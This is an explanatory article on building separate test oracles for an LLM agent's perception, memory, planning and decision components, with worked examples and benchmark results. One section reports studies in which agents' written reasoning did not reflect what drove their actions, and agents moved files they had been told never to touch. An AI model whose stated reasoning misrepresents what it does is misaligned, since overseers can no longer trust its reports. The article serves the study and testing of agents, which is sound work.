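# Test oracles for the separate capabilities of LLM agents: checking perception, memory, planning and decisions

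## What a test oracle is and why agents are checked part by part

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output for a test input is correct. It can be a table of known answers, a written rule, a second program or a person looking at the screen.

Oracles are harder to find for agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) pursues a goal over many steps by taking in observations and choosing actions. Evaluators have mostly checked only whether the agent had completed its task by the end of a run. When it fails, this check doesn't show developers what went wrong. A more recent approach is to build a separate oracle for each of the agent's capabilities, typically perception, memory, planning and decision-making.

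### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues' *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject. In a 1981 text quoted by Michael Bolton on the testing blog DevelopSense, Howden described an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". He wrote that it could take many forms, from hand-calculated values to informal descriptions of what the program should do.

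The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a test oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To accept that answer, the tester has to know that 1900 is not a leap year, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

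Around 1980 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to the extreme case of programs that people write because they do not know the answer. She concluded that full oracles are rare and that testers rely on partial ones, as Cem Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A partial oracle can rule out some outputs without identifying the right one. For example, someone who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject an answer of 7,000,000.

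Kaner distinguishes two kinds of oracle error. In a miss, the oracle accepts an output even though the program did something wrong. For example, a test that checks only whether the answer is 4 will pass a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2. In a false alarm, the oracle rejects correct behaviour. Kaner's example is a test that expects a network printer to print a page within a minute. If another computer has just sent the printer a long document, the page comes out late and the test reports a fault, even though the printer is working properly.

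Barr and colleagues define the same distinction formally. Let G be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and D the oracle the tester has. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, which means it has no misses (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any tested behaviour a). D is complete if it accepts everything that is right, which means it has no false alarms (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general, no practical oracle is both sound and complete. Since G is unavailable for all but trivial programs, testers can only estimate how much D differs from it.

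*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose oracle determines the expected final state by replaying a reference solution in the agent's own environment, but does not undo the changes afterward. If scoring happens after the session ends, the oracle reads the state left by the reference solution instead of the agent's, so it can pass an agent that did nothing.

### Kinds of oracle

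Oracles differ mainly in the source of their standard for correctness. One source is a stated specification, such as the leap-year rule, which the oracle applies to the output. Another is a reference output, which the tester compares with the actual output; it may come from a table, an earlier version of the program or a second program written independently. A third source is a relation that must hold between several runs. If a program computes eˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and the tester can check this without knowing either value. When none of these is available, a human has to judge the output. Testers can also check for crashes, which takes little effort and works on almost any program because a crash is nearly always a fault.

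An LLM can also write the oracle, for instance by turning a function's documentation into checks, or it can judge the output itself, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Mughal and Bilal warn against treating an LLM judge as a source of correctness by itself. The judge may apply a written specification or criteria that a person supplied, or it may rely only on what the model learned in training. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, the judgment uses no specification at all. They advise asking what one would point to if someone challenged the verdict of any such oracle. This advice also applies well to agents, where LLM judges are common.

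### The agent loop and its four components

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the agent perceives its environment, updates its internal state and acts. The action changes the environment, and the next round starts from that changed environment. The loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, component outputs and actions in one run.

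The loop is the main reason to look inside a run. An error in an early step can affect every later step and become visible only at the end, when it is hard to tell which step caused it. Huo and colleagues note that agents that fix reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, find that task completion is still the main measure of agents, although it can give little detail about failures, especially when most models fail most tasks. They survey separate evaluations of planning, memory and tool use, which show an agent's strengths and weaknesses in more detail.

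In vision-language navigation, for example, an agent follows a written route instruction through a building, using camera views. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanTest, a testing method that builds separate oracles for a navigation agent's perception, memory, planning and decision components. Each oracle compares the component's output with a reference output, and CanTest uses the results to trace a failed run to one component.

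Their experiments take place in a simulator of indoor scenes. At every step the agent receives three colour images, one facing forward, one left and one right, and it can choose among four actions: Move Forward, Turn Left, Turn Right and Stop. The Stop action ends the run. There are two ways to fail:

- The agent stops too far from the target. In symbols, d(p_final, p_target) > δ, where d is the distance between the agent's final position and the target position, and δ is the largest distance that still counts as arriving.
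- The agent exceeds the step limit, or t > T_max, where t is the number of steps taken and T_max the number allowed.

An agent that walks up to its target but never chooses Stop therefore fails the second condition. Neither condition depends on how the agent reached its position.

Suppose a household robot is told to walk from the kitchen to the bedroom and stop at the mirror. The table shows the input and output of each of its components.

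| Component | Takes in | Puts out | Example from the mirror task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images of the current view | Objects, obstacles and layout | A mirror, ahead on the left |
| Memory | What the robot has perceived so far | A record of places visited and scenes observed | Left the kitchen, crossed the hallway |
| Planning | The instruction, the observed environment and the memory record | A route to the target | Hallway, bedroom door, mirror |
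| Decision | Current perception, memory and the planned route | The next action | Turn Left |

The components depend on one another. Memory can only store what perception delivers, and a plan built on a faulty record is likely to be faulty too. When the robot makes a wrong turn, the original error may have occurred several steps earlier.

### Four errors and a harmless one

In one run the robot reaches the bedroom and stands in front of the mirror, but perception does not list it among the objects in view. The robot turns away to continue the search and finally stops beside a window in another room.

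In a second run, perception works well but memory fails. As the robot crosses the hallway into the bedroom, it loses its record of having come from the kitchen. With no earlier room on record, the planner treats the bedroom as the starting point, and the robot walks out again.

A planning error can occur even when the robot recognises every room and remembers where it has been. For example, its route loops through the living room and the study, and it runs out of steps while still in the study. In a decision error, the plan can be short and correct, with a left turn at the end of the hallway, but the decision component issues Turn Right and the robot ends up in the bathroom.

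These cases are modelled on failures that Chen and colleagues analysed by hand, although their memory example involves a robot that moves between two bedrooms. An oracle that checks only the end of the run gives all four the same verdict, because each robot ends up in the wrong place, but the remedies have little in common. For the missed mirror, Chen and colleagues suggest combining what the agent perceives at neighbouring steps, so that one bad view matters less. The robot with the memory failure needs a better link between its short-term and long-term memory, and the robot that took the long way round needs a better route planner. For the robot that did not follow a good plan, they propose limiting how freely the decision component may depart from the route.

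Suppose the robot labels a cabinet as a refrigerator on its way out of the kitchen. A perception oracle would correctly reject that label. But the instruction doesn't depend on the cabinet, so the plan and actions don't change, and the robot still stops at the mirror within its step limit.

An error is an output that the component's oracle rejects, and a failure is a run in which the agent does not complete its task. The mislabelled cabinet is an error without a failure, and Chen and colleagues stress that not every error leads to one. A list of errors is therefore not enough to explain a failed run, which may contain a dozen errors of which only one mattered. Finding that one takes a further step, such as correcting a single output and running the agent on from there. An error in a successful run still deserves attention, because the same confusion could cause a failure under another instruction.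 If the robot had been told to stop at the refrigerator, it might have stopped at the cabinet.

### Outputs without a fixed expected value

The simplest oracle stores the expected output before the test and compares it with the actual output. This works for the leap-year function, but it doesn't work for much of what an agent's components produce, for two reasons.

First, many outputs have to be judged by their meaning. Perception may report a "sofa" where the reference output has "couch". A memory record may read "left the kitchen and crossed the hallway" or "came through a hallway from the kitchen", and both are right. Huo and colleagues call correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many different outputs are acceptable for the same input, and which ones are acceptable can depend on the context and on who is asking. Repeated queries can also give inconsistent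 outputs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*).

A word-for-word comparison would therefore raise constant false alarms, but an oracle lenient enough to treat "desk" and "table" as the same thing would miss the error when a robot goes to the wrong one. This problem is worst for perception and memory, whose outputs are largely descriptions. It is less serious for the decision component, which picks from four actions, so a program can compare its choice with the expected action exactly.

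The second reason is that the correct value often depends on what happened earlier in the same run. The answer to whether 1900 was a leap year is always no, but what the robot's memory should contain at step 12 depends on what the robot saw in steps 1 to 11. The record should mention the hallway if the robot went through it, but the same record would be false if the robot went through the living room instead. The best remaining route likewise depends on where the robot is by then, and the expected action depends on the current plan.

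The formal definition of an oracle covers history-dependent outputs like these. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, so its verdict on one step can depend on all the steps before it. In practice, however, the tester cannot write down the expected value before the run begins. Dobslaw and colleagues describe a similar problem with inputs, where later inputs often depend on earlier outputs and a test with fixed inputs may no longer be enough.

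The two difficulties make each other worse. Because the model's outputs vary, two runs of the same instruction can diverge after a few steps, and a reference output saved from the first run may be wrong for the second. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites both natural-language outputs and long interaction histories as the reasons testers use learned judges. A learned judge can interpret loose wording, but it still needs the facts of the particular run. These have to come from a source that tracks the robot during the run, such as a log of everything in view at each earlier step, or a planner with a full map of the building that can work out a route from the robot's current position.

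## Dividing the agent and recording what each part produces

Before testers can check a component, they have to decide what counts as one and how to record what it produces. The agent's design limits both choices.

### Choosing the parts

A component is worth checking separately if testers can record its output and find out what it should have been. It also helps if developers can fix the component without rebuilding the rest of the agent. The household robot's perception meets these conditions because it produces labels at every step, an image-annotation model can supply reference labels, and developers can replace the vision model without changing the route planner.

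The division into perception, memory, planning and decision suits an agent that moves through a building. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, divide agents into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use instead. They describe each step t as a series of functions, where x_t is the observation, m_t the state of the memory and g the goal:

- Retrieval: c_t = φ(x_t, m_t) selects the memories that are relevant to the observation.
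- Reasoning: r_t = R(x_t, c_t) interprets the observation in the light of those memories.
- Planning: u_{t:t+k} = P(g, r_t, c_t) gives the next several actions.
- Action choice: the agent picks one action u_t, guided by the plan, r_t and c_t.
- Tool use: the action produces a result o_t.
- Memory update: m_{t+1} = ψ(m_t, h_t) adds the new experience h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t).

Retrieval and update are separate functions here, so a tester can distinguish an agent that never stored a fact from one that stored it but didn't retrieve it. Tool results are also represented separately, which matters for agents that edit files or book flights. But there is no function for perception, because the observation x_t is taken as given. If the robot fails to recognise the mirror, the tester has to record that as a reasoning error.

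*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of dividing an agent, including one with six modules: perception, memory, action, planning, reflection and learning. The source of that division, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), lists perception, brain, planning, action, tool use and collaboration in its abstract, while its body has six broader headings, including environments and evaluation.

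A separate reflection module lets a tester see whether a bad plan got past the agent's own review. Learning is harder to check this way because it can include changes to the model's weights between runs. These changes leave no output at any particular step, so testers have to compare runs from before and after them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schemes have perception, planning, memory and tool use in common, though they use different terms.

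All of these divisions can hide faults in the code that connects the parts. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. Mismatched data formats were the root cause of 28.0% of them, and changes in outside software that the projects depend on caused another 21.9%. If a planner writes a good route in a format that the next program can't read, a planning oracle will accept the route but the robot won't move. Testers can catch this by recording what each component receives as well as what the previous one sent.

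### Access to the outputs

Some agents consist of separate modules, such as a vision model, a database and a route planner. Testers can record each module's output as it passes to the next. Chen and colleagues' CanTest method needs such outputs, including the boxes that perception draws around objects, a description of what the agent remembers and its planned route.

Other agents use a single model that writes out its observations and plan before it acts. Even if the text has a separate heading for each component, the model may not base its action on what it wrote under those headings.

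When a single model exposes only its actions, testers can check those actions and their results. To learn anything about its perception or memory, they have to question the model separately or, if they have access to its weights, train a classifier on its internal activations.

### Whether the written plan drives the action

In a modular agent, the planner's output is an input to the decision component, but a single model that writes a plan and then acts may ignore its own plan. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' stated plans and reasons may be plausible justifications after the fact. In that case, an oracle that rejects the plan has found a mistake in text that did not affect the run.

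To test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its action, researchers change the text and observe whether the action changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026), for example, describes a method that replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and runs the agent again from there.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested two models in a small file system where the agent must archive unlocked log files and never touch locked ones. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write its reasoning for each history, and then swapped the two texts. Neither model ever moved the locked file when given its own reasoning for that history. When given the reasoning from the other history, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The models moved the file about as often when it was unlocked (45 and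 41 pairs), so the action depended almost entirely on the supplied reasoning.

But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The action seemed to follow the text's conclusion about what to do, so a tester who corrects a stated observation can't assume that the action will change with it. In a harder version, where the file's lock had changed since the agent last saw its value, the swap still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

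In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence when gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid world. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that went with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that went with the prompt.

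Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the text, at a median of 0.49 of the length. In 753 decisions the text announced a choice, and in nearly all of them the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). In those cases the announcement could not have determined the choice, although the earlier reasoning had influenced it. In three cases the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

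These results come from small models in simple environments, but they are a reason not to treat every sentence of an agent's reasoning as a component output. Testers can run a swap on their own agent before relying on an oracle for its written plan. They can also separately test whether the agent's action matches its stated reasoning.

### How asking can change the run

If an agent doesn't normally write out its memory or plan, the tester can ask for them, but the request may change what the agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often an agent's attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule. Qwen3-8B broke it in 22.8% of attempts when it acted directly and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. A tester who asks for written reasoning may therefore test a much safer agent than the one users have.

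The answer can also affect later steps if it stays in the agent's history. Keeping earlier notes helped agents that otherwise acted without reasoning, but the notes went out of date. When a file became locked after a note had described it as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. To measure such effects, *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) asks the agent for a plan and keeps it in the history for the rest of the task. It then replays the same actions and observations without that exchange and compares the model's internal states between the two runs.

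Testers can avoid affecting the run by asking the question on a copy of the agent's history and discarding the answer, as Okcu and colleagues did when they asked about the state of the grid. But the answer may not predict how the agent acts. In tests on Mouseli and Moayedi's saved histories, Qwen3-8B identified locked files almost perfectly, as long as the last lock status it had seen was still current. Yet when it acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files that its history correctly showed as locked. Even when the experimenters placed an accurate table of every lock right before the command, 32% of its attempts broke the rule, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning.

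### Checks against the input and against the world

Suppose the robot passes a bed, perception labels it "sofa", and memory stores "sofa". Whether memory made an error depends on what the record is checked against. A check against the input tests whether a component did the right thing with what it received, so the record passes. A check against the world tests whether the output is true of the environment, or works in it, so the same record fails. The table shows the results of both checks for other records memory might have stored after perception's mistake.

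| Memory stores | Check against the input | Check against the world |
|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | Accepts | Rejects |
| "bed" | Rejects | Accepts |
| "desk" | Rejects | Rejects |

Memory might store "bed" if the model used the fact that the room was a bedroom to correct the label. A check that compares memory with the input would then raise a false alarm, unless its rules allow such corrections.

Checking a component's output against its input shows whether that component introduced an error. For memory, this requires only the log, since the tester can compare the record with the labels that perception sent. Planning is harder to check this way because the reference output has to be the best route given the robot's information, including any errors in it. Checking the output against the world avoids this problem if an expert model (a separate model or planner that supplies reference outputs)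 can find the best route on the true map. It also shows whether the next component can rely on the output, but it can count one mistake several times as it passes between components.

CanTest uses both standards. It checks perception, memory and planning against the world, using labels from an image-annotation model and routes from a planner with the full map. But it checks the robot's action at step t against the input, by comparing it with the action that the robot's own plan from step t − 1 specified.

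As a result, CanTest counts storing "sofa" as a memory error, but does not count following a bad plan as a decision error. If the decision component departs from a bad plan and gets the robot back on course, CanTest counts that as an error. Chen and colleagues list only one type of decision fault, an action that deviates from the plan. Their advice to limit the decision component's freedom fits this standard, but would be poor advice for an agent whose plans are often wrong.

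The choice of standard can also change which component CanTest identifies as the cause of a failed run. CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest error whose correction makes the run succeed. Suppose perception labels the bed "sofa" at three steps in a row. Correcting one label leaves two wrong ones in memory, so the run may still fail, but replacing the whole memory record once may make it succeed. CanTest would then attribute the failure to memory, even though memory stored exactly what it received. If memory were checked against its input instead, it would not be a candidate for the cause.

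In Chen and colleagues' experiments on three navigation agents, the decision component accounted for 24% to 27% of the failures that CanTest found. Checking decisions against the expert's route could raise or lower this share, because following a bad plan would count as an error and useful departures from the plan would not. The share also depends on the test instructions, which CanTest generates itself, giving less weight to components in which it has already found many failures. With the same oracles and randomly generated instructions, the share was 26% to 31%.

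### What the log must hold

A tester who wants to keep both kinds of check available needs the following at every step:

- The instruction and the raw observation, such as the three camera images.
- Each component's input and output, including the full plan. If the agent overwrites its old plan, nobody can later compare an action with the plan that preceded it.
- The contents of memory before and after the step, and the entries that the agent retrieved. Some memory systems hide their stored entries, so the log can hold only what they return.
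- The exact prompt and reply of every model call. By default, the chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from the prompt, so a saved conversation may contain text that the model no longer had.
- The chosen action, its result and any error message.
- The true state of the environment, such as the robot's position and the objects in view. Only a check against the world needs this, and outside a simulator it may be unavailable.
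- The model version and its settings, which testers need if they want to restore the recorded state later.

In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record much of this with OpenTelemetry, a common tool for tracing what software does. They create one trace for each turn, meaning a user's message and the agent's response. Within the trace, each memory access, model call or tool call has its own entry, called a span, with a name, start and end times and other details. A shared label links all the traces of one conversation. Several other agent tools also offer traces, but Kohl and colleagues found only basic conventions for structuring and naming them, so a check written for one tool may not work with another. Many projects also record too little. Shah and colleagues found that weak error handling and limited logging often made simple coding mistakes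 hard to diagnose.

### What developers test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. The researchers classified by hand a sample of 759 of the roughly 127,000 test functions in these projects.

Tools and similar resources, such as databases and parsers, accounted for 29.7% of the sampled tests in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. The part in which the model reasons and plans accounted for 5% or less in both, and prompts for about 1%. Because 1% is only about four tests in each sample, the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. In other machine-learning projects, developers typically devote 24% to 30% of their tests to the model. Hasan and colleagues suggest that agent developers concentrate on the parts they can reliably control and verify.

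The tests are also mostly conventional. Direct assertions, which compare a result with an expected value or condition, appeared in 81.5% of the framework tests and 72.9% of the application tests. Only 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests used DeepEval, a library that scores outputs with an LLM judge.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports a related weakness in the testing of code that depends on the model's output. In eight of the ten agents studied, the tests ran a smaller share of the lines in this code than in the project as a whole. They also caught few of the faults that the researchers inserted there.

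Kohl and colleagues propose structural testing, which checks an agent's internal steps automatically. The tester replaces the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared replies through the same interface. Because the replies never vary, the rest of the agent should behave the same way each time. The tester then writes assertions about the trace, for instance that the agent called a certain tool. If an assertion fails, the test stops, and the trace helps developers find the step that went wrong. Developers can run these tests after every code change. Kohl and colleagues recommend following the test pyramid from software engineering, with many small tests of single parts, fewer tests of how the parts interact and fewest of the whole agent.

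For the household robot, a mock could always return the route "hallway, bedroom door, mirror". An assertion could then check that the route reached the decision component unchanged, which would catch the data-format faults that Shah and colleagues often found. But the test never runs the real model, so it would pass even if that model always planned a detour through the study.

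## Checking perception

Testers check perception by comparing what the agent reports seeing with a reference output for the same view. For the household robot, both the report and the reference are lists of objects, each with a label and a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object in the image). An agent that operates a computer or phone needs a slightly different check because it has to find buttons and links on a screen.

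### Where the reference comes from

A simulator stores the position and type of every object, so it can supply a reference for each camera view with no extra work. But this works only in simulated scenes, and the labels can be wrong. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined scenes for object-goal navigation, in which an agent must find an object of a named type in an unfamiliar home and stop beside it. They found that some visible objects had no label and others had the wrong one. A manual audit removed 23% of the runs in one set of 3,000 test runs, which uses the same collection of scanned buildings as CanTest.

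Human annotators can label real photographs and screens, but this is a lot of work. For Im, Jo and colleagues' *MobiBench* (2025), 27 people marked the valid actions on 4,173 phone screenshots. LLMs suggested candidates, the annotators corrected them, and a majority vote among three people settled each step. Human labels also contain mistakes. When researchers revised ScreenSpot, a common test of finding elements on screens, they re-annotated 11.3% of its examples, according to Yuan, Yao and colleagues' *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026).

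An expert model needs no annotators and works on any image. CanTest's image-annotation model, RAM, supplies the expected boxes as well as the labels. But an expert model can make mistakes, and if it makes the same mistake as the agent, the oracle accepts the error. Even strong models don't reproduce human annotations closely. When Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated homes, it reported the goal object in 95.9% of the views that showed it, but its full object lists often differed from the annotations. It also took 9 to 17 seconds per step, compared with one second for a small specialised model.

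For agents that operate screens, the reference can come from the page's structure, a machine-readable tree of its buttons, links and text fields. *ECHOES* (2026) combines such trees with screenshots and recorded runs to build seven perception tests, ranging from single elements to changes between two screens. This takes little effort, but the captured structure may not match what is on the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 agent failures to screenshots, page structure or other captured evidence that did not reflect the live interface. For example, one agent's tool always reported a display of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. A reference built from the agent's captures would contain these faults too.

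Testers who have none of these sources can still check whether perception gives consistent answers for related images.

### Matching objects and measuring overlap

Suppose the robot reports a sofa, a lamp and a mirror, while the reference lists a couch, a mirror and a rug. Before scoring the report, the tester has to match the reported objects to the expected ones. A common method pairs the bounding boxes that overlap most and rejects any pair whose overlap is below a minimum, often 0.5. An unmatched expected object is one the robot missed, and an unmatched reported object may be a false detection.

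Recall and precision summarise the result. Recall is the share of expected objects that the robot found, and precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 4-by-4 boxes are aligned except that one is shifted to the right by 1, they share an area of 3 × 4 = 12 and together cover 16 + 16 − 12 = 20, so their IoU is 12/20 = 0.6. If the second box is also 1 lower, the IoU falls to 9/23, or about 0.39. For two 40-by-40 boxes, the original shift of 1 would leave an IoU of about 0.95. The same small error in position can therefore put the box for a cup below the IoU threshold while the box for a wardrobe still passes.

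### CanTest's perception score

CanTest combines labels and boxes in one error score for each step:

ε = (1/N) × Σ (label distance − IoU)

The sum runs over the N objects in the view. An LLM supplies the label distance, from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for a contradiction. The score therefore ranges from −1, when every label and box is exactly right, to 1, when all are completely wrong. Chen and colleagues call the first term a similarity, but they prompt the LLM for a distance. Only a distance makes sense, because with a similarity a correct label would increase the error.

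The result depends heavily on which objects the tester counts. Suppose the robot labels a sofa correctly, with an IoU of 0.6, and misses a mirror. The sofa contributes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The prompt sets the distance for an empty label at 0.8, so the mirror contributes 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the average is 0.1. But Chen and colleagues define N as the number of objects "detected in the current view". If that means objects the robot detected, the mirror drops out and the score improves to −0.6. They don't give a rule for pairing objects or a score at which perception counts as wrong, so anyone who reuses the formula has to choose both.

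Subtracting overlap from label distance can also hide a wrong label. The paper's prompt gives "cabinet" and "refrigerator" a distance of 0.6, so a cabinet labelled as a refrigerator, with a perfect box, scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A correctly labelled cabinet whose box has an IoU of 0.3 scores 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, which is worse. For a robot told to stop at the refrigerator, the wrong label is far more serious than the loose box. Separate limits for labels and boxes would avoid this problem.

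### Which mistakes should count

A mirror may be in the same room as the robot but hidden behind an open door. If the reference list includes it, the oracle will raise a false alarm, so the list needs a visibility rule. Liu and colleagues leave out objects that take up less of the image than a threshold set for each category. They also count a run as successful only if the agent stops within 0.25 m of a point from which the goal fills more than 5% of the image. Such rules can change the results considerably. The success rate of the agent Uni-NaVid on one test with six object types fell from 62.5% to 49.0% under their corrected evaluation, which includes the 5% rule.

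Most visible objects don't matter to the task. If the robot matches ten objects with a score of −0.6 each but misses the mirror it is looking for, its CanTest score rises only from −0.6 to −0.47. Liu and colleagues compared four perception models with the same navigation policy, the model that chooses the agent's actions. The table shows how often each model reported the goal when it was visible, how well its object lists matched the annotations and how often the agent succeeded. The agent always received the correct distance to the goal.

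| Perception model | Goal recall | F1 for all objects | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' own model | 77.9% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |

Liu and colleagues' own model has the best F1 score, but the agent succeeded more often with GPT-6 Astra. Goal recall alone doesn't predict success either, since their model has the lowest recall but the second-highest success rate. Their explanation is that GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3-VL-4B more often reported objects that were not there, and an agent that wrongly believes it sees the goal may stop in the wrong place. A perception oracle should therefore record how often the agent misses the objects its task depends on and how often it reports them when they are absent.

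Accuracy on a single image may also be a poor predictor of performance on a whole task. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) asked models to draw a box around the target in the first image of a mission. Their average IoU correlated only moderately with their performance on full missions (r = 0.46).

The remaining choice is how specific a label must be. Liu and colleagues examined scenes that used 2,408 different labels, and an agent that stopped at a couch could fail because the annotation said "sofa". They merged the labels into 540 classes. The corrected scoring raised the success rate of the scripted explorer that produced their training examples from 72% to 96%, mainly because it now got credit for stopping at valid objects with other names.

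However, testers should merge two labels only if no test instruction depends on the difference. Some instructions may require the robot to tell a desk from a table, for example, but CanTest's prompt gives that pair a distance of 0.3 regardless of the instruction.

### Finding the right element on a screen

An agent that operates a screen usually acts by clicking, so in the standard test of its perception the model gives a point instead of a box. The model receives a screenshot and a short instruction, and its answer is correct if the point falls inside the box annotated around the target element. *ScreenSpot-v2*, the revised version of ScreenSpot, has about 1,270 such tasks on phones, computers and websites. ScreenSpot-Pro has much larger screenshots (up to 5120 × 2880 pixels) of professional software, with smaller targets, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes.

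The best open models that Yuan and colleagues tested score 93% to 96% on the older test, ScreenSpot-v2, which leaves little room for higher scores. *Seg2Click* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter model scores 94.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 but only 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Some of the remaining errors on ScreenSpot-v2 are correct clicks that the annotation doesn't cover. For example, a shop may link both the picture and the name of a product to the same page, but the annotation has a box around only one of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore judge a click by its effect. Their program performs the click in a browser, records what happens and compares this with the effect of clicking the annotated target. It blocks any request that would change data on the server, so each click starts from the same state.

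They applied this check to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two working websites. Of the clicks that the box rule had rejected, about one in five did the right thing on a code-hosting site and about one in three did on an online shop. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so people had to judge what a click would do. They accepted 14.4% of the clicks that the box rule had rejected on web pages, but only about 1% on phones and computers, where a function usually has just one button. Counting the accepted clicks as correct raises a model's score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. New models typically beat the previous best by a similar margin (the median is 1.15 points), so the box rule can determine which of two close models ranks higher.

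Judging clicks by their effect also produces errors. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 targets where the two rules disagreed and found two false results. In one, the "Delete" links for three different labels opened the same confirmation window, so the program treated them as equivalent.

A box can also be too large to show whether a click is right. A click anywhere on a volume slider lands inside the slider's box, but only one position sets the volume to 40%. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) annotates one box for the whole control and another for the part that produces the requested setting. The eight models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the control much more often than the right part of it. The best model reached the exact setting in 22.8% of cases on average. These are older models, so the figure is weak evidence of how current ones perform.

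An agent may click the wrong element because of a perception error or because it chose the wrong target. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a missed click as a location error only if the agent's written reasoning names the correct target. This method depends on the reasoning reliably reflecting what the agent was trying to do.

### Giving agents perfect perception

An oracle can show that perception makes errors, but not how much those errors lower the agent's success rate. To measure that, researchers replace the agent's perception with true information and see how much more often the agent succeeds. Four studies from 2026 did this with simulated environments.

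The agent in *StopWatch* consists of two models. One writes down which objects are in view and how far away the goal is, and the other reads this text along with the camera images and chooses an action. Liu and colleagues tested the same action model on 2,309 runs, first with the predicted text and then with the true text. In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 carry out household tasks using a list of visible objects from either a vision-language model or the simulator.

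In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a robot that handles objects receives a dot marking its target. The dot's position comes either from a model or from the target's true position. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) replaces the tools that a smart-home agent uses to locate people and sounds with tools that return the true positions.

| Study | Success with predicted perception | Success with true perception |
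|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 69.6% | 91.6% |
| *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* | 47.1% to 48.8% | 60.3% |
| Lim and colleagues | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| *OmniSmartHome* | 47.1% | 51.1% |

The largest gain is in *StopWatch*, where the task depends directly on recognising an object. Correcting only the distance, in views where the model had already reported the goal, raised success by 9.0 points. Correcting the object lists as well added another 13.0 points. With perfect perception, the agent was only 4.5 points behind the scripted explorer. But these gains may overstate how much imperfect perception has to reduce success, because the action model was trained only on true text and never learned to cope with mistakes. Liu and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 52% to 89%, but it compares two separately trained policies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perception.

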